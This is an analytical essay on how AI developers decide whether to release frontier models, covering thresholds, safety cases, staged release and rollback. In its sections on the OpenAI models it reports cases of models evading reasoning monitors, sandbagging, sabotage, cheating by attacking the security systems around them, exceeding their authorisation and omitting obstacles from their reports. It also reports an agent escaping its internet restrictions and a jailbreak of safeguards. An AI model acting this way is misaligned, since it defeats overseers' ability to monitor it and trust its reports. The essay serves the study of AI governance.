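When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision goes against whoever has the burden of proof. The company will release Lathe if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but will have to withhold it or add safeguards if the company has to prove that it is safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Putting the burden of proof on developers seems sensible, because they have the model, the test results and the usage data, and they collect the revenue. If outside critics had the burden instead, they would have to prove the danger of a system they may not have access to. The qualification "safe enough" is important because nobody can prove that a useful coding agent will never contribute to a break-in.

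Withholding a model also does harm, because the holes Lathe would have found stay open. If nobody has decided how much evidence would be enough, the delay could go on indefinitely, because there is always another test to run. A developer that accepts the burden of proof should therefore write down beforehand what evidence would meet it.

When useful evidence is on its way, the company still has a reason to lean towards waiting. It can end a delay whenever it likes, but it can't undo a break-in or recall open weights. The argument is weaker for a monitored service, which the company can at least switch off.

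### Capability thresholds and safety margins

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds rather than estimates of p. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues say a complete rule of this kind would include a measurable sign of danger, a matching measurable standard of protection, and an explanation of why meeting that standard keeps the risk tolerable. If the company can't meet the standard, it should pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in early company policies.

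OpenAI's rules have two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company's earlier rule, as Fortune (2025) described it, was not to release anything above "medium" risk. This was closer to the current rule than it sounds, because the old rating took account of safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough protection could have passed under either rule.

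The main advantage of a threshold is that a company can choose it before anyone knows how the next model will score or how much money depends on it. This works only if the company then keeps the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

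A threshold also needs a margin, like the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues propose, because testers cannot find every capability that internet users will find after a release. Mowshowitz makes this point about testing in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

Suppose Lathe's developer would worry if the agent could break into half of all systems like the 20 in its test, and expects customers' better scaffolds to add 15 percentage points to the agent's success rate after release. The developer therefore wants to be 95% sure that Lathe's present success rate is below 35%. A score of 3 out of 20 is just low enough, because the 95% upper bound on the true rate is then about 34%. If Lathe scores 4, the company has to act, even though the success rate it worries about corresponds to a score of 10. With 200 test systems, it could accept a score of about 29%. A larger test can remove much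 of the margin without making the decision less safe, but the 15 points for later improvements would remain.

The cost of a wide margin depends on what the company does when a model crosses the line. A false alarm costs little if the company only adds a filter that few customers notice, but it may cost most of the $300 million if the company cancels the release.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required protections called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But in a small trial, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people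 with only the internet. The company had ruled out the danger for all its earlier models, but concluded that it could not do so for Opus 4.

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with the Level 3 protections as a precaution. Filters checked conversations for help with such weapons and blocked a narrow range of answers, and the company tightened its security to make the weights harder to steal. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, did not need the protections.

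Anthropic's decision is good evidence that a company can act when it cannot rule out danger, without waiting for proof. But the decision was fairly easy because the safeguards were ready, they affected few honest users, and Anthropic could still sell the model. It therefore gives little evidence of what the company would have done if the only safe option had been to withhold the model.

It also doesn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant effect of models from mid-2025 on novices' success. This makes a false alarm somewhat more likely, though the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if it was a false alarm, taking the precaution was probably a good decision given the burden it imposed.

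### OpenAI's Astra models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

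OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. As of 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold.

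The rule worked as written this time, and OpenAI accepted a slowdown because of a suspicion. But the company had just had the Hugging Face incident and had already stopped some training because of it, so it would have been under pressure to tighten its security anyway. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold.

OpenAI confirmed the suspicion on 1 September, when it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this test, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests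 led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file.

If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have kept working with a Critical model under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks. That supports acting on suspicion, but one correct suspicion doesn't show how often such suspicions would be wrong.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Access went first to a limited set of organisations and was to widen to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI could therefore release a model that had reached the "Critical" threshold if the safeguards were good enough, but that is harder to measure than whether a model can break into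 a browser.

The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests written to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still have about even odds of getting past Astra's refusals within eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also had filters and could restrict suspicious accounts. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation.

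One of the safeguards had also become weaker. OpenAI relied partly on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to do this, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. That may be true, but monitoring is meant to protect people if the judgement about Astra's behaviour is wrong.

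OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gave no probability, so nobody outside the company could compare the remaining risk with the benefits. It did acknowledge that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems.

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. The model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorisation and reporting honestly on its work, and capability thresholds had little to do with the decision. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain as saying that OpenAI had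 "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, but Jain described the bar only in general terms.

OpenAI can evidently withhold a finished model because of how it behaves, even when the model is in other ways an improvement. But this decision was easier than it looks. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and release a later version. Users only had to make do with a similar model for several weeks. Withholding a model with no close substitute would be a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to do this.

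GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the 17th, includes a section on "blocker deception", and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, and it reached Critical for cybersecurity.

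A tendency to leave out obstacles resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. The tendency may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the old standard or OpenAI lowered the standard, because they don't have GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests.

### Safety cases

If a release depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, the developer needs to explain why it thinks they are. A safety case does this with claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes, a safety case applies only to a specific context, so one written for Lathe as a monitored service would not cover publishing its weights.

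Suppose the main claim is that, over the next six months, Lathe is very unlikely to help a criminal break into a well-protected system. The company supports it with three smaller claims:

1. Few criminals can open an account. Staff posing as criminals made 200 applications with false identities, and 4 succeeded.
2. A criminal with an account will rarely get harmful help. Hired hackers made 500 serious attempts, and the filters stopped 450.
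3. If the filters fail, monitoring will stop the attack in time. In 100 drills, the company closed the account in time in 90.

The company argues that a criminal has to get past all three safeguards. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is 2% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 5,000. Suppose a reviewer then notices that the filters and the monitoring use the same detection software, so any request that gets past one will get past the other. The third safeguard adds nothing, and the chance is 1 in 500. The company would have underestimated the risk tenfold even though all its test results were correct. A reviewer can find this kind of mistake much more easily when the company has written its argument down.

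Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument for a model's safety: that it lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, and that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Developers have had to shift between these arguments as models improve. In 2025, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was not capable enough to reach the company's High threshold. It could not argue this for Astra, so it had to argue from the safeguards and the model's good behaviour.

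### One-sided arguments

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that safety cases encourage people to argue for a conclusion they already hold. Engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather they look for ways the system could cause an accident.

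The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, most likely because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the one that probably destroyed the aircraft.

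An AI company could easily do the same. Its safety staff may start work on the safety case after management has chosen a launch date, and its earlier models will have seemed safe enough.

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth having. He wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on the dangers. Another reply to Leveson is that a company without a safety case makes the same optimistic assumptions, but nobody can see them. This reply is good if an independent reader examines the document, but weaker otherwise, because other people may rely on an official-looking safety case and stop checking for themselves. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue for safety cases in *Safety Cases*, but they also list questions of method and implementation that researchers have yet to answer.

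A company can answer much of Leveson's objection by paying someone to argue the other side. For Lathe, this person would get the list of three claims and a week to try to refute them. They would succeed if they found the shared detection software.

### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI adopted this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines it published on 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

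卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run.

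The guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A recent incident at OpenAI showed why this might be necessary. In August, the company had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Mint reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If that alert was top priority, staff took several times as long as the rule allowed.

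The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal deployment or release. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes safety cases before runs it expects to increase capability significantly, and that older frameworks had focused too much on finished models. For releases, OpenAI still relies on the Safety Advisory Group's review of capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's November account mentions safety cases among its new processes, but states only that the group "may" review their conclusions.

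Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed all of them, but would not amount to an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that a list of known risks leaves out the unknown ones. He also wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that the power to stop a run does not belong to only one level of management. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. This seems especially useful, because a company that counts only successful attempts will get fewer warnings as its containment improves.

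More documents will not help if the staff have too little time to write them well. David Robinson used to lead the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models. After leaving, he wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it moved from one launch to the next, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. One former employee's view is limited evidence, but few people were better placed to know how those reports were written.

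### What company frameworks promise

Most developers' written rules are vaguer than OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with wording such as "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will".

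Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting commitments that others have already made. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the median was 20% and copying the best commitments would have earned 75%.

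The companies' rules are weakest in the parts most needed for making a decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. No company committed to a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk, and several measured risk relative to their competitors. As a result, an outsider often can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its promise.

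The scores describe documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without the test report it had promised in its framework. A company can also score well with a threshold that is far too high, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments existed rather than whether they were wise. Some of the scoring was a matter of judgement, and they disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ranking therefore deserves less weight than the finding that even the best framework scored only about a third of the maximum.

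These documents are starting to matter legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is small compared with the $400 million at stake in Lathe's release, and a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

Anthropic did weaken its commitments in 2026, though it gave a different reason. It had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that appeared too late for Stelling and colleagues to assess. Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

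This could be true. If the careful companies stop, the careless ones will build the most capable models, and customers will use those instead. But OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases rests on the same reasoning, and any company that believes it is more careful than the others can use that reasoning to justify carrying on. The old commitment would have mattered most in the situation where Anthropic now wants to be free to decide.

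Anthropic still delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks after removing the promise. OpenAI also went beyond what its framework required when it paused training after the Hugging Face incident. InfoCom notes that OpenAI did this without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Neither company would have broken a public commitment by going ahead.

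## Staged release and correction after release

A developer that still can't tell how dangerous a model is can release it in stages, widening access step by step and deciding at each step whether to continue, change something or stop. Each step produces evidence from real use that the developer could not have collected beforehand.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any passage of text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that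 it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so it could hope only to gain time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Stanford researchers, describes that time as intended for testing for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society adapt.

In May OpenAI turned the experiment into a series of steps.

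| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI published the weights of each version, so it could not take any of them back. Every release was open to the whole public, and only the model's capability increased from one to the next. Before the May release, the company considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would replicate it, and what users had done with the smallest version. It thought many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, so publishing it would change little.

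Four universities and research institutes studied the full model while only the smaller versions were public. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell University study found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the best of the model's attempts, so the result applies to a propagandist using the model rather than to the model alone. Cornell later had readers rate the credibility of articles from different sizes of the model out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little to what people could already download. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

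Detecting GPT-2's text was hard. Automated detectors were right a little over 90% of the time, and OpenAI thought a useful one would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Suppose that 1 in 100 posts on a website comes from GPT-2, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both GPT-2's posts and people's posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495 that people had written.

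OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reports that some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but showed little technical understanding. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model in November, but it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. A government's propaganda unit, for example, would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a public forum.

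Critics had attacked the decision from the first week. Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that public awareness protects people against deceptive technologies, such as Photoshop, but not against destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons. People who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Zhang therefore wanted the public to see as much of GPT-2 as possible, and suggested that OpenAI at least commit to a release date. He also doubted that the model was good enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's showcase sample, a story about unicorns, gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving enough evidence for them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing in part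 that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

Withholding the model also delayed public access by less time than the release dates suggest. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them also withheld their versions, but a few days later two computer scientists from Brown University published a copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its own version for another ten weeks.

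Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but the worry about it highly reasonable at the time, and both judgments seem right. The evidence for harmlessness is a little weaker than it looks, because spam is hard to trace to the model that wrote it and because GPT-3 replaced GPT-2 as the better tool within a year. Nobody observed what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February, either. Still, if the full model had been nearly as dangerous as some headlines implied, somebody would probably have noticed.

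The mistake did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the full model and had smaller versions to work on in the meantime. People can call GPT-2 a false alarm today only because OpenAI eventually released it. If the company had never done so, its fears would have remained untested, and people might even have thought them justified.

### Degrees of access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but a developer can also keep the model the same and change who may use it and how. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the options from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an API, and downloadable weights in between. Staged release fits a little awkwardly on this list because it is a way of moving along the gradient rather than a position on it. In a fully open release, the developer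 publishes the other components, such as the training data, along with the weights.

More open releases make it easier for outsiders to study and audit a model, but harder for the developer to control its use. More closed releases concentrate power in a few wealthy companies, which then decide what counts as acceptable use for people in countries and cultures they may know little about. Solaiman found that large companies' releases had become more closed after GPT-2, while most fully open models came from groups founded on a principle of openness.

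At most levels the developer can also vet its users. This works better for a hosted model than for a downloadable one, because vetted researchers can pass downloaded files to others. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days. Even if a developer plans its stages carefully, a leak may make the model public before they are complete.

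### The value of a trial before an irreversible step

Suppose Lathe's developer is thinking of publishing the weights of a small version called Lathe Mini. It sees a 90% chance that this would do $10 million worth of good on balance, and a 10% chance that it would do $200 million worth of harm. In millions of dollars, publishing at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

so the company should withhold the weights, which is worth zero. But it could first offer Lathe Mini as a monitored service. Say that this trial costs $1 million, does no harm itself, and reveals the danger in 80% of the cases where there is one. If the company publishes only after a clean trial, the chance of a harmful release falls from 10% to 2%, and the plan is worth

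0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 − 1 = 4

The trial has made the release worthwhile, when the company would otherwise have had to reject it. Even a trial that detected just over 60% of the bad cases would have made releasing better than withholding.

The trial is valuable mostly because nobody can recall published weights. If the company could withdraw a harmful Lathe Mini fast enough to limit the damage to $20 million, releasing at once would be worth $7 million and running the trial first would be worth $7.6 million, so the trial would add $0.6 million instead of $4 million. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument for keeping such choices open when they analyzed whether to build on wild land.

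Real trials are imperfect. If a dangerous Lathe Mini did $10 million worth of harm before the trial exposed it, the plan's value would fall by $0.8 million. If the trial also raised a false alarm about one good release in five, the value would fall by another $1.8 million. The plan would still be worth $1.4 million, but a company with slightly worse numbers should keep the weights to itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview

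On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but refused to release it to the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for public release since GPT-2. The evidence of danger was better than it had been for GPT-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the model, working on its own, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's written policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the company relied on its own judgement rather than applying a set threshold.

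The staged release began inside Anthropic. Before letting staff use an early version of the model widely from 24 February, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. A day was too short to test the long-running tasks that most concerned Anthropic. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on staged deployment and monitoring, and less on a single initial check.

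The next stage was Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers got an equally capable model.

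Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often the work of volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

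Fixing the flaws went much more slowly than finding them. Anthropic had told the volunteers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some volunteers asked the company to send fewer reports. Anthropic adds that most of the flaws were still within the 90 days it allows before making a flaw public, and that it was probably missing some unannounced fixes. But attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders know about and have not fixed, so the number of fixes is a much better measure of the head start's benefit than the number of discoveries.

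In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the shortage of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. This objection is fair, although Anthropic has a decent reason for not publishing details of flaws that have not been fixed. Schneier also claims that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, which is harder to accept. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

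Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the restricted model since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, explains that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from what an earlier leak had revealed about the company's habits. They reportedly did not attack anyone. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed for the article, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access, and thought a leak was bound to happen. He also assumed that China already had the model, but that is a guess. Unlike in the Stable Diffusion leak, nobody obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the intruders out.

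Limited access also has a political drawback. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* opposes ever-tighter restrictions, arguing that they put more power over AI into fewer hands. Glasswing gave some of the richest companies in the world a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. The competitors got some benefit, since they use the same browsers and operating systems, but they could not scan their own code with the tool. Anthropic partly reduced this problem by admitting about 150 more organisations in June.

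On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but passed risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Sam Altman had already called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The quick release confirmed the suspicions of the AI critic Gary Marcus, whose *The revenge of Claude Mythos* compares Mythos to GPT-2 and accuses Anthropic of playing the media.

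Altman runs a competitor, and Marcus's argument would be stronger if Anthropic had released the model without the new safeguards. The timing is still awkward, because on 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this, and it released one 18 days later. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem, so the safeguards may have been ready, but an outsider can't tell whether they were or whether the company lost patience. By November, Anthropic was offering the less restricted Mythos models to any security team or biology researcher that passed its vetting, and OpenAI had adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra.

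### What a trial can miss

A trial can be large enough for a problem to occur without the developer learning of it. Suppose that Lathe makes a dangerous mistake once in 50,000 conversations, and its developer runs a trial of 100,000. The chance that the mistake happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000, or 86%. But if people notice and report only 5% of such mistakes, the chance that the developer hears of at least one is 10%. To raise that chance to 86%, the developer would need a trial of 2 million conversations.

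A reporting rate of 5% is close to the rate for side effects from medicines. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that voluntary reporting typically missed about 94% of side effects. Automated monitoring can catch more. If it caught half of Lathe's failures, the chance of seeing at least one would be 63%, but it would still catch only the kinds of failure it had been set up to recognise.

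Some harms take longer to appear than any trial lasts. If programmers gradually lose the ability to check Lathe's work, or attackers discover its security holes a year later, a first month without problems is very little evidence of safety. A longer trial helps only if the company measures the right thing. The GPT-4o user trial measured approval, so its results would probably have looked just as good after three months.

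The early users may also be unrepresentative. Glasswing's partners were vetted professionals working under contract on their own software. Their experience is good evidence of how useful the model is and what accidents it causes, but not of what a fraudster or a lonely teenager would do with it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, to cover a wider range of uses. A board would also protect testers who might otherwise keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing their access. This seems clearly better than letting the developer choose, but criminals would not apply to the board, so to learn about misuse the developer has to pay testers to imitate them or wait for real cases.

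These problems are worse with open weights. A trial of Lathe Mini as a service tests the model together with the company's filters and monitoring, which anyone who downloads the weights can remove. If the trial therefore caught only half of the dangerous cases instead of 80%, the plan to test and then publish would be worth −$2 million, and the company would do better to withhold the weights. It could catch more of these cases by attacking its own model before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

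A trial is also useless if the developer would release the model whatever the results. By the end of a trial, the developer is under pressure to release because customers are waiting and a launch date is set. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to publish the full GPT-2, but it did not say how bad the findings would have to be.

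### Monitoring and rollback

Once a model is in use, its developer has to find out what is going wrong. OpenAI's governance framework lists several ways to learn of problems, including automated monitoring, staff reports, user complaints, and calls from regulators or journalists. A response team then judges how serious the incident is, contains it, and looks for the cause. Anthropic keeps Fable users' conversations for 30 days so that it can investigate incidents, though some customers dislike this. Even with good records, the cause may be hard to find. For example, an attacker who uses Lathe for one step of a break-in leaves a conversation that looks like ordinary debugging.

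The quickest remedy is a rollback, in which the developer withdraws a model or restores the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback prevents further harm but can't recover stolen data. The decision to roll back, like the decision to release, may also be mistaken.

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationalities, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

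The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic released Fable again the next day.

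On this evidence, the withdrawal was a false alarm, and a fairly damaging one. Paying customers lost access to a model for almost three weeks, and people who were using Mythos 5 to fix security holes lost access to it. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming questions than the old one. However, nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and the government had to decide before anyone had run the comparison with other models.

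Anthropic and several partners have since started to draft a common scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each one by how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would apparently have scored low on added ability. An agreed scale would be most useful when a decision is urgent and there is no time to devise one.

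### Duties to report incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports.

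| Rules | Kind of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
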